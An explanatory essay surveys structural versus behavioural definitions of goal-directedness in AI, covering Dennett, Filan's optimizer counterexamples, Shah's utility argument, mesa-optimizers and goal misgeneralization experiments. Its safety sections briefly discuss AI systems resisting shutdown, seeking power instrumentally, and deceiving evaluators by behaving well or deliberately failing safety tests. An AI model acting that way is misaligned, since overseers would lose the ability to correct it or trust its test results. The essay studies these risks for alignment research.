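# Defining goal-directedness in AI systems by internal structure: search, objectives and learned optimizers

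## What it means to define goal-directedness by internal structure

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal of one's own. People readily attribute it to a chess player or a hungry rat, but less confidently to a chess program. Proposed definitions are either behavioural or structural. A behavioural definition depends only on how a system responds to its inputs. A structural, or mechanistic, definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so of two systems that behave identically, one may be goal-directed and the other not. The best-known structural definition, from 2019, counts a system as an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. Researchers still disagree about which kind of definition is right.

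### What a system was selected for, and what it is after

Insects sustain complex hierarchical societies without understanding what a society is. Evolution favoured instincts that keep the colony going, and each insect follows its instincts. The colony's survival explains why the instincts exist, but no insect needs to aim for it.

Machine learning creates the same gap. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Given an input, the units compute intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to the output. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how bad the outputs were. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the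 loss, and the cycle repeats many times. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how things go. Training then makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. The system's policy is the rule it ends up using to get from situations to actions.

Loss and reward determine which weights persist in a network, much as survival determined which traits persisted in insects. The training procedure does not itself give the network the aim of lowering loss or gaining reward. An image classifier can become very good at lowering its loss without representing the loss internally, and a trading program could accumulate money and influence without representing either. Training might also produce a system that represents an aim and works towards it, but that aim may differ from the loss. Any of these systems could perform well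 in training.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic behavioural account in *True Believers* (1981), where he described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore its physical makeup and assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this last strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense, and being a believer requires nothing more.

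A thermostat counts as goal-directed if the only requirement is that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well. We can predict that the thermostat will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". Clams and apple trees qualify for similar reasons.

Dennett himself raised the objection that the intentional stance might apply to everything, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, we would predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett answered that the stance adds nothing here, because everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance does help predict a chess opponent's moves. Very many moves may be legal, but perhaps only half a dozen are sensible,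 and assuming that the opponent wants to win identifies those.

This seems to make goals depend on how clever the observer is, since an engineer can understand a thermostat without the stance. Dennett rejected that conclusion. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition for attributing goals. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different sensory inputs, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours, which gives a reason to group them under a goal. A thermostat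 fails this condition because one simple mechanism covers everything it does.

Dennett's treatment of the thermostat is closer to the structural family than its reputation suggests. He pointed out that the same device, connected to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its "belief" is about temperature only because somebody wired it to a boiler. If it is also given eyes that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition complicates its insides and leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being reorganised. Rich, versatile, predictable behaviour therefore puts heavy constraints on a system's internal structure, though it doesn't determine which algorithm meets them.

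Later researchers tried to turn the stance into a measurement. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines one such attempt, by MacDermott and colleagues. They count a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it optimizes that function. For the goal of reaching the cheese in a maze, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest and a mouse that always makes the uniquely best move scores highest. Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random wandering now gets the mouse there as surely as determined pursuit, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the modeller has set up the problem.

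They are equally critical of mechanistic approaches. Someone looking inside a system would still have to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain number of minutes. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. This difficulty is serious for determining which goal a system has, but it seems less damaging for determining whether the system compares outcomes in the first place.

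### Two robots in a maze

Two robots have to reach the exit of a small maze. The first has a map, searches over the possible routes, counts the steps in each and follows the shortest. The second has a table that lists a move for every square, such as left or up. Its designer copied these moves from the shortest routes, so the two robots make identical moves from every starting square. We can predict both robots' moves perfectly by assuming that their goal is to reach the exit.

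Then somebody moves a wall so that it blocks the corridor both robots have been using. The first robot, if it can see the change, searches again and takes the best remaining route. The second reaches the blocked square, reads "go left" and bumps into the wall. Because it is still on the same square, it reads the same entry again and keeps repeating the move. If the change opens a shortcut instead, the second robot still arrives, but by a route that is no longer the shortest.

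Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point with two players of noughts and crosses. One works out its best move from the rules by looking ahead, and the other reads its moves from a lookup table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first player still plays optimally, but the second follows its table and keeps making three in a row.

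A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that these systems do differ in behaviour once we count what they would do in other situations. That is correct, and it answers the simplest version of the example. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a view that this reply does not refute. Two systems could match in everything they do and would do under any input, and still differ in the information processing that produces their behaviour. Block used the name psychologism for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on that processing. A structural definition likewise makes goal-directedness depend on how a system produces its behaviour.

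For the maze, a perfect match would take a table with an entry for every possible arrangement of walls. A grid of 15 by 15 squares, each either open or walled, has 2²²⁵ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. That is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so nobody will build such a table. But a robot can cope with moved walls without a table that large or a search. In a maze with no loops, a robot that keeps one hand on the wall will pass through every corridor and eventually find the exit. Its rule is a heuristic, because it maps situations to actions without comparing the results of alternatives. So getting past the moved wall doesn't show that a robot was searching, although getting stuck there does show that it wasn't searching over routes with an up-to-date map.

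### The rat and the spoiled food

Psychologists faced this problem with animals long before large neural networks existed. According to the prevailing theory for much of the early twentieth century, a rat learns a maze by strengthening links between stimuli and responses. Edward Tolman argued instead that the rat forms a map. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the experiments that grew out of this debate. In one classic result, rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to a reward faster than newcomers did, which is hard to explain if learning depends entirely on reward.

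Experimenters later moved from mazes to levers and set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of what it brings about, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. The devaluation test checks for both. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat it until it wants no more. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. This prevents the rat from learning afresh that pressing leads to something it doesn't want, so it has to rely on what it already knows. If the rat stops pressing, or presses much less than it would for food it still wanted, the action is goal-directed, whereas if it keeps pressing regardless, the action is a habit.

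The result depends heavily on training. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* summarises findings that moderately trained rats adapt to the change and overtrained rats do not. Dolan and Dayan report the same pattern in people. Dolan and Dayan also describe evidence that damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes rats fall into habits early, while damage to a neighbouring part keeps their behaviour goal-directed even after long training. The same lever press can therefore come from either of two mechanisms. Experimenters use the devaluation test, which is behavioural, to draw a conclusion about internal structure.

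Reinforcement learning supplies a more exact version of the contrast. A model-based learner acquires an internal model of its environment, a record of which situations follow from which actions, and uses it for planning: it works out where different sequences of actions would lead, adds up the reward along each, and picks the best. A model-free learner has no such model to consult. It stores an estimate V of the total reward to expect from each situation onwards, and corrects the estimate after every step by a fraction of the prediction error

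δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the situation it was in, s′ the one it has reached, r the reward it received on the way, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose pressing the lever has a stored value of 10, each update corrects a tenth of the error, and the food then becomes worthless. The model-based learner predicts that pressing the lever leads to food, finds that food is now worth 0, and doesn't press. The model-free learner's stored value is still 10 and falls only when it presses the lever, to 9 after one unrewarded press and about 3.5 after ten.

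Animals mix model-free and model-based strategies. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which people made a first choice that usually led to one situation and occasionally to another, and then a second choice that might bring a reward. When a reward followed a rare transition, a purely model-free learner would repeat its first choice, while a model-based learner would tend to switch, because the other option normally leads to the situation where the reward was found. A blend of both strategies fitted the participants' choices best, and the proportions varied widely from person to person. Classifying a whole person as either goal-directed or not would leave out most of this detail.

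Some critics also object to equating goals with planning. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents can have intent, contrary to the common assumption that intent requires planning and a causal model of the world. However, "model-free" describes only the learning method. A large neural network trained by such a method might still have learned to plan internally, using a model that no engineer built into it.

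### Why safety researchers want a structural definition

When we call a system goal-directed, we predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Shah observes that people make this kind of prediction when they worry that an AI system would stop them from switching it off because it could not achieve its goal once off. Past behaviour supports the prediction only if whatever produced that behaviour will keep producing the same pattern, and the intentional stance gives no reason to expect this. The robot with the table had a perfect record until the wall moved, but anyone who had read its program would have known that the record was not reliable evidence of what it would do next.

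*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons why behaviour alone is not enough to judge goal-directedness. A system that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability, and its behaviour would look the same as if it lacked the goal. A system with goals its developers would reject might also behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because doing so serves those goals. The second case is more troubling for behavioural definitions, since such a system would have reason to produce the behaviour that evaluators find reassuring.

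Researchers also want to know whether a system would adopt instrumental goals, meaning goals it pursues as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that means such as staying in operation, gaining resources and improving one's own abilities help with a very wide range of final goals. If so, a system could come to seek power even though nobody trained it to. Shah treats power-seeking as a consequence of goal-directedness rather than part of its definition, because power is useful for so many different goals.

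The argument applies only to a system whose final goal is large enough in scale for extra resources to help, and which works out that they would help and acts on that conclusion, even when it leads to extreme actions. The thermostat has a goal in Dennett's sense but does not meet these conditions. It only compares one reading with one setting, so it cannot take the consequences of being unplugged into account, and nobody expects it to defend its power supply.

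## 2008–2018: Optimization defined by its results, and the counterexamples

Power-seeking is a worry with systems that reliably push the world towards particular outcomes, so one obvious way to define such systems is by how far they push it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure this that requires no knowledge of how a system works inside.

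### Counting the outcomes that would have done as well

The measure starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by preference. We take the outcome that the system achieved, count how many outcomes rank at least as high (including that one), and divide by the total. A small share means that the system hit a small target. Yudkowsky then converts the share into bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal:

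optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes, or 1/256 of the total, are at least that good. Since 256 is 2⁸, the system has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Reaching the best outcome would take 10 bits, and reaching the worst would take none, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

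Real outcomes are rarely equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore restates the measure using a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Eight bits then means that the default probability of an outcome at least this good was 1 in 256. A ball in a bowl would roll to the bottom by default, so its reaching the bottom counts as almost zero bits.

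Optimization power measured this way depends heavily on the default. One commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that most of the work in saying how hard a task is goes into finding the default probabilities. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first exerts vastly more optimization power, although both are equally easy to press.

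Measured optimization also depends on whose preferences are used. Any exact sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so relative to a preference for the sequence that came up, the flips show 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky guarded against this with two conditions. Stating a system's preferences and optimization power must shorten the description of what someone will observe, and there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. For example, "it always lands heads" fully describes the behavior of a coin that always lands heads, so adding that the coin prefers heads doesn't improve the description.

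With these conditions, the proposal comes close to a quantitative version of the intentional stance. Like that stance, it depends on the observer, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as a set of moving parts, without needing to mention goals.

### The bottle cap and the liver

An outcome usually has many causes, and we can't tell from a count of bits which of them to credit. A natural way to decide is to ask what would have happened without the system. Under the general definition this gives, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system were absent or behaved randomly. In August 2018, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan criticized definitions of this type, which he took to include Yudkowsky's.

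Filan worried that reinforcement learning might produce a network that itself optimizes for a measure that has so far correlated with the reward. He wanted people to be able to recognize such a network before deploying it.

One of Filan's counterexamples, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, or with a loose one, the water would probably evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. A secure cap keeps the water in much more reliably, so by the general definition it optimizes for water staying in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimizing happened earlier, when somebody designed it.

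Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's version doesn't have this problem. A cap is more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer, so it fails the condition about better descriptions. But Filan was uncomfortable with this answer, because a system can fall short of the optimum in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and he thought such a system should still count as an optimizer. For example, a chess program might have a bug that makes it misjudge certain endgames. Anyone with the code and enough patience can compute each of its moves, including the mistakes, so "it is trying to win" becomes the worse description. Yet it would be odd if the program stopped being an optimizer because somebody obtained its code.

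One reader of Filan's argument accepted that kind of result. The reader compared the bubbles in a pan of boiling water, which grow, drift towards lower pressure, split and vanish, to bacteria, which feed, move, divide and die. The reader argued that we don't call bubbles agents because we understand how they work, and that agents and optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. Filan replied that even if he understood a machine running the upper confidence bound algorithm down to the physics, it would still seem to him to be optimizing. That algorithm is a short rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts: play the one whose payout could plausibly be highest, given the results so far. Filan's reply seems right, at least if the word "optimizer" is to be useful to engineers, who often know how their systems work.

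Filan's other counterexample is his liver. If it were removed or behaved very differently, he would not stay alive or earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to make the balance much higher. The liver therefore scores close to the maximum on the objective "money in Filan's account". It is also complicated and has no short physical description, so it can't be ruled out the way the cap was. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance, and better to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

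He offered an explanation for the connection between the liver and the money. Evolution produced the liver while selecting for creatures that reproduce, and a creature that stays alive and digests its food can also hold a job. The liver doesn't need to have income as a goal, just as an insect doesn't need to have its colony's survival as a goal.

### Attempts at repair

Both counterexamples are products of an optimizer, a designer in one case and evolution in the other. A commenter therefore suggested keeping the definition but using it for a different term. A system would be "downstream from an optimizer" of an objective if the objective's value were much higher because of the system. Filan agreed that the history mattered but thought the new definition still gave wrong answers. There are many more Holiday Inns than there would be without the Earth's crust, but he didn't think this made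 the crust downstream from an optimizer of Holiday Inns. He also didn't think his liver was downstream from an optimizer of his income, although the definition implies that it is.

The discussion then turned to whether the liver should be called a health optimizer, since it affects the bank balance through health. The same reasoning could be repeated for more and more direct effects, until every object optimizes for exactly its own physical effects. To prevent this, the commenter proposed penalizing complicated objectives, with complexity measured in the observer's own concepts. The liver's objective would then depend on the observer's education. For a layperson, "health" would be the simplest good description of it, while a medical scientist could use a more detailed one.

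Another suggestion was to check whether a system still achieves its result when circumstances vary. An ordinary bottle cap keeps water in only under a narrow range of conditions, whereas a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms would keep it in even against people determined to get it out. This test is more demanding but still behavioural. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) later based a definition on robustness to disturbance.

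Under another proposal, an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible actions that affect it, and connect the sensing to the acting in a way that tends to raise an objective. This excludes both of Filan's cases by describing how a system works. The bottle cap senses nothing and has only one possible action, and the liver senses blood, which carries very little information about a bank account. The person who proposed the definition accepted that bubbles might still qualify if drifting another way counts as a possible action.

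### A Go player with a better player behind him

The cap and the liver meet the general definition without being optimizers. Filan later described the opposite case, optimizers that don't meet the definition, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The name comes from a thought experiment about moral responsibility in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, and she seems responsible for the killing even though she could not have avoided it.

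In Filan's version, he is playing Go, imagining what would follow from various moves and choosing the ones that make winning more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing very badly. Suppose Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning, so by the general definition he isn't optimizing for a win. His presence raises his side's chance of losing from 1% to 40%, so by the same definition he is optimizing for a loss.

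One commenter replied that we have picked the wrong goal. If Filan cared only about his side winning, failing to let Shin play would be a shortcoming, so perhaps he is optimizing for winning by himself. The commenter saw that this reply could excuse anything, since people can always be described as optimizing very hard for doing exactly what they do. The remedy would again be to allow only simple goals.

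But the commenter also saw that simplicity doesn't help with an agent who is mistaken. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and she likes paintings, so she presses it often. In fact the button destroys them. Judged by results, her goal is to destroy paintings. To identify her actual goal, we have to ask what pressing the button would do in the situations she might, for all she knows, be in. We then have to either impose our own view of which situations are likely or find out hers. The definition therefore has to take into account the agent's beliefs as well as the results of her actions.

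### A utility function for everything

A similar problem affects attempts to define goals by utility functions. An expected utility maximizer picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. Some arguments about AI risk held that a superintelligent system would have to act like this, because acting otherwise would leave it open to exploitation, which it would presumably not allow. For example, a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples can start with an apple, pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the same apple.

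Rohin Shah argued in December 2018 that this does not show that such a system has goals, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. His construction is simple. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the action the system takes next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over 100 steps the system scores 100 on U, and a system that departs from the policy at least once scores at most 99. The original system is therefore a perfect maximizer of U, whatever it does.

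This works as it stands only if the system keeps running whatever it does. If the policy sends a robot over a cliff at step 10, the robot scores 10 in total. Stopping at the edge would lose one point but leave 90 more steps to score, for a total of 99. A commenter who had worked on an earlier version of the construction pointed out that this can be fixed by giving the system 0 at every step after it departs from the policy. Stopping at the edge then scores 9, so going over is optimal again. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming that the process never ends.

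Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that others had made the observation before Shah. Shah's example was a robot that twitches, for instance because a random number generator drives its motors. It maximizes the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. If it breaks down, we can say it was maximizing a function that gave 1 to breaking down at that moment. It will do nothing to protect itself, unlike a robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible. The same trick works on definitions of optimization, since for any path a system takes we can invent a ranking that puts each state above the last. *Defining optimization*, a research group's wiki page, describes the equivalent worry as no serious threat, but says a good definition has to clear it up.

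We can block the construction by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, and not on the history or the actions. Shah answered that we then need a reason to expect an AI system to have preferences of that kind. Yudkowsky has objected that training provides one, because training that grades systems on later outcomes will weed out those that run in circles, whatever strange utility function we could write down for them. That may well be true, and it is a good argument for expecting goal-directed systems, but it relies on a fact about training. Shah denied only that the mathematics could establish the conclusion without such a fact.

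### Allowing only simple goals

The most developed reply came from Ronny Fernandez in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). He accepted the construction but thought it missed a connection between maximizing expected utility and being goal-directed. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximizing expected utility. The "best" way might be the one that takes a particular observer the least work. For example, we predict a chess program by asking what we would do to win, because working through its code by hand would take too long. "Best" might also mean the shortest program that predicts the system. The twitching robot can be predicted by a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or by one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks those to which the invented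 utility function assigns a 1. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed.

Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. Fernandez took this to mean that observers would largely agree. They might for a large system, but for a small one the translator could easily be longer than the difference we are trying to measure.

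Shah thought that Fernandez's idea captured something about how people use the word "goal", and he had suggested something similar himself. But he thought it was too broad to serve as a premise in an argument about AI risk. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want something, yet they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. This objection is stronger against the version that depends on the observer than against the one about the shortest program. Another commenter raised a problem for both versions. To find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximizer, we would have to work out its behaviour and compare it with what various maximizers would do, and by then we could see directly whether it was going to deceive us. Alternatively, we could notice that its architecture resembles a maximizing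 algorithm, but then we would be basing our predictions on the architecture.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but said he did not know how to draw the line in theory. He thought that a system known to maximize a utility function explicitly represented inside it would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple to be represented that way. This test still favors simple goals, but it depends on what the system contains.

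Filan also concluded that a better definition should involve the internal details of the algorithm. His example was gradient ascent, which is like gradient descent but raises a score instead of lowering a loss. He called it an optimization algorithm because he could tell that each step improves the objective a little. Ideally, he wrote, people could tell from a system's source code whether it was doing optimization, since the purpose of defining optimization is largely to avoid running systems that do it. The 2019 paper on learned optimizers used the bottle cap example to motivate a definition of this kind. But in a later review of his argument, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that avoided his counterexamples and let people tell from a system's workings whether it was an optimizer.

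## 2019: An optimizer defined as a system that searches internally

Filan had asked for a definition that depends on a system's algorithm and not on its effects. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed what became the best-known one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The options can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar.

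The definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is meant to separate a system's purpose, which is what somebody or something optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but not necessarily a goal.

### The definition clause by clause

The search has to happen inside the system. A bottle cap runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, however carefully someone designed it. The liver isn't one either, since nothing in it compares ways of raising a bank balance. The Go player with a master standing behind him still counts, because he compares moves by how likely they are to win. The definition classifies all three of Filan's cases correctly because it ignores results completely. However, nobody can apply it to a system without knowing how the system works.

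The space of options can be almost anything. A route planner searches through routes, and gradient descent searches through settings of a network's weights. Gradient descent holds one setting at a time and moves to a slightly better one nearby, rather than listing candidates, but Hubinger and colleagues still count it as search. Their definition sets no minimum number of options, though Hubinger spoke of a large space and a large amount of selection when Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021). Size plausibly matters because the more candidates a system rejects, the more its output depends on the criterion used to reject them.

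That criterion is the objective, and the system must also represent it explicitly. This requirement rules out inventing a utility function to fit whatever a system happens to do. It is the hardest part of the definition to apply, and Filan put a deliberately awkward case to Hubinger. A bad programmer writes a program to get through a maze quickly. The variable "my_utility" holds a function that scores paths by their length, and "my_maximizer" holds a procedure that actually minimizes. The two mistakes cancel, so the program finds the shortest path.

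Going by the variable names, one would conclude that the program's objective is to find the longest path. Inferring the objective from the program's results instead would make the definition behavioural. Hubinger answered that the objective is the negative of the function stored in "my_utility", because the program scores paths with that function and then picks the lowest score. This answer is based on the program's mechanism, but only someone who understands both the scoring and the selection can discover it. A trained network has no variable names, so to find its objective, a researcher has to work out which of its numbers act as scores from how the rest of the network uses them.

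### A network built to search

Learning algorithms, planning algorithms and the maze robot that compares routes on its map all count as optimizers under this definition. The robot with a table of moves does not. Image classifiers generally don't either, since they don't usually run an optimization of their own.

Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a neural network that meets their definition. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for playing video games. It is a variant of the deep Q-network, or DQN, which takes the screen as input and estimates the total reward to expect after each available action. This estimate is the action's Q-value, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest one. TreeQN looks ahead before estimating the Q-values, whereas an ordinary DQN computes them directly from its summary of the current screen.

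It starts by turning the screen into a list of numbers, z. For each action, a learned transition function turns z into a prediction of the next situation, and a learned reward function predicts the reward on the way there. TreeQN then applies the same functions to each predicted situation, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, that makes 4 + 16 = 20 predicted situations. Finally, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from each situation at the bottom of the tree, and the estimates pass back up. In the simplest version,

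Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ · max Q(z′, a′),

where r(z, a) is the predicted reward for action a, z′ is the situation predicted to follow, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ discounts later rewards. At the last level, the estimated value of the final situation takes the place of the maximum.

Suppose γ is 1 and the agent can go left or right. Going left earns no immediate reward but leads to a situation whose best continuation is worth 8. Going right earns 3 and leads to a situation whose best continuation is worth 2. Left scores 8 and right scores 5, so the agent goes left. The options are sequences of actions, the objective is predicted reward plus estimated value, and both are inside the network.

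However, Farquhar and colleagues were more cautious about what they had built, writing that TreeQN could also be viewed as a model-free method with an unusual arrangement of layers. They trained the whole network to produce good Q-values, and little in that training forced the transition function to predict what would happen in the game. On average, TreeQN beat a comparable DQN in eight of nine Atari games, but inspection of the trees showed that agents frequently didn't take the actions on the highest-scoring branches. An agent that searches again at every step has some reason to leave a branch it scored highly earlier. Still, the result suggests that the tree may have ended up serving purposes other than planning. Engineers can give a computation the structure of a search, but that doesn't guarantee that its parts represent what a search needs them to represent.

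TreeQN searches because its designers built a tree into its network. Hubinger and colleagues were more interested in the possibility that a DQN with a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm without being designed to.

### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and their objectives

If that happened, there would be two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, which searches through possible networks. The mesa-optimizer is the trained network, if it also searches. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above the base optimizer and is meant to produce or improve it, while a mesa-optimizer is one level below. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, and doesn't refer to a separate agent inside it.

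The base objective is the criterion training uses to select a network, such as low loss or high reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network's own search uses to select outputs. Programmers write down only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good performance.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish both from the behavioural objective, which is what the system appears to be optimizing. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. They accept that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, but only a system that runs a search has a mesa-objective. The behavioural objective of a brick or a bottle cap may be as uninformative as the utility function that Shah constructed to fit any behaviour.

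A system can have an informative behavioural objective and still lack a mesa-objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a set of agents trained to play the video game Dota 2 at around professional level. They plainly behave as if they are trying to win. Nobody had the tools to check how they worked inside, but Hubinger guessed that they were mostly a collection of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective. In his view, they looked purposeful because training had selected the heuristics for winning.

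The gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective gives rise to what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a mesa-optimizer to pursue the objective it was trained on. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intended. Solving the outer problem perfectly would still leave the inner one. The reason shows up in a pair of equations:

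θ\* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π for a policy, π_θ for the policy that the network with weights θ follows, and E for an average over situations. In the second equation, the network chooses the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. In the first, training chooses the weights whose policy does best on O_base. Training thus scores only the policy, and O_mesa affects the score only through the policy it leads to. (The equations assume that the network finds the best policy for its objective, which a real one might not.)

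### Red doors

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In every training maze the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then give the same score in every situation the agent meets, so training can't favour one over the other. The agent then faces mazes with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors. If its mesa-objective is to reach doors, it goes to the blue door, and Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. If its mesa-objective is to reach red things, it navigates just as skilfully to the red objects, and they call it pseudo-aligned. It might also fail to navigate at all, as many networks do in unfamiliar conditions. The pseudo-aligned agent is more dangerous than one that can't navigate, because it competently pursues the wrong objective.

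Researchers later ran a close equivalent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. In a follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent in a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so such counts can include accidental contacts. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the design, training agents to find objects that vary over three colours and four shapes.

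The gem experiment shows that an agent's behavioural objective can differ from the base objective in the way the red-door example describes. It doesn't show that the agent had a mesa-objective, because a network of heuristics that steers towards yellow would behave the same way.

On AXRP, Filan objected to the structural approach on the grounds that gradient descent selects mainly for behaviour, so the behaviour that training produces might be easier to predict than the internal structure. Hubinger agreed with the premise. But the agent that seeks doors and the one that seeks red things behave identically throughout training, so selection for behaviour can't determine which of them we get. That depends on the inductive biases of the training process, its tendency to produce some kinds of network rather than others that perform equally well. One such bias favours simple networks, and we have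 to know a network's internal structure to judge whether it is simple. This is a good reason to want a structural definition, although researchers also have to understand the biases before they can use the definition to make predictions.

Training can fail to distinguish two objectives even when the environment contains the information needed to do so. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. One agent maximizes button presses and another maximizes lamplight. An observer could infer from the ten-second delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But both agents press the button as often as they can, so training scores them equally.

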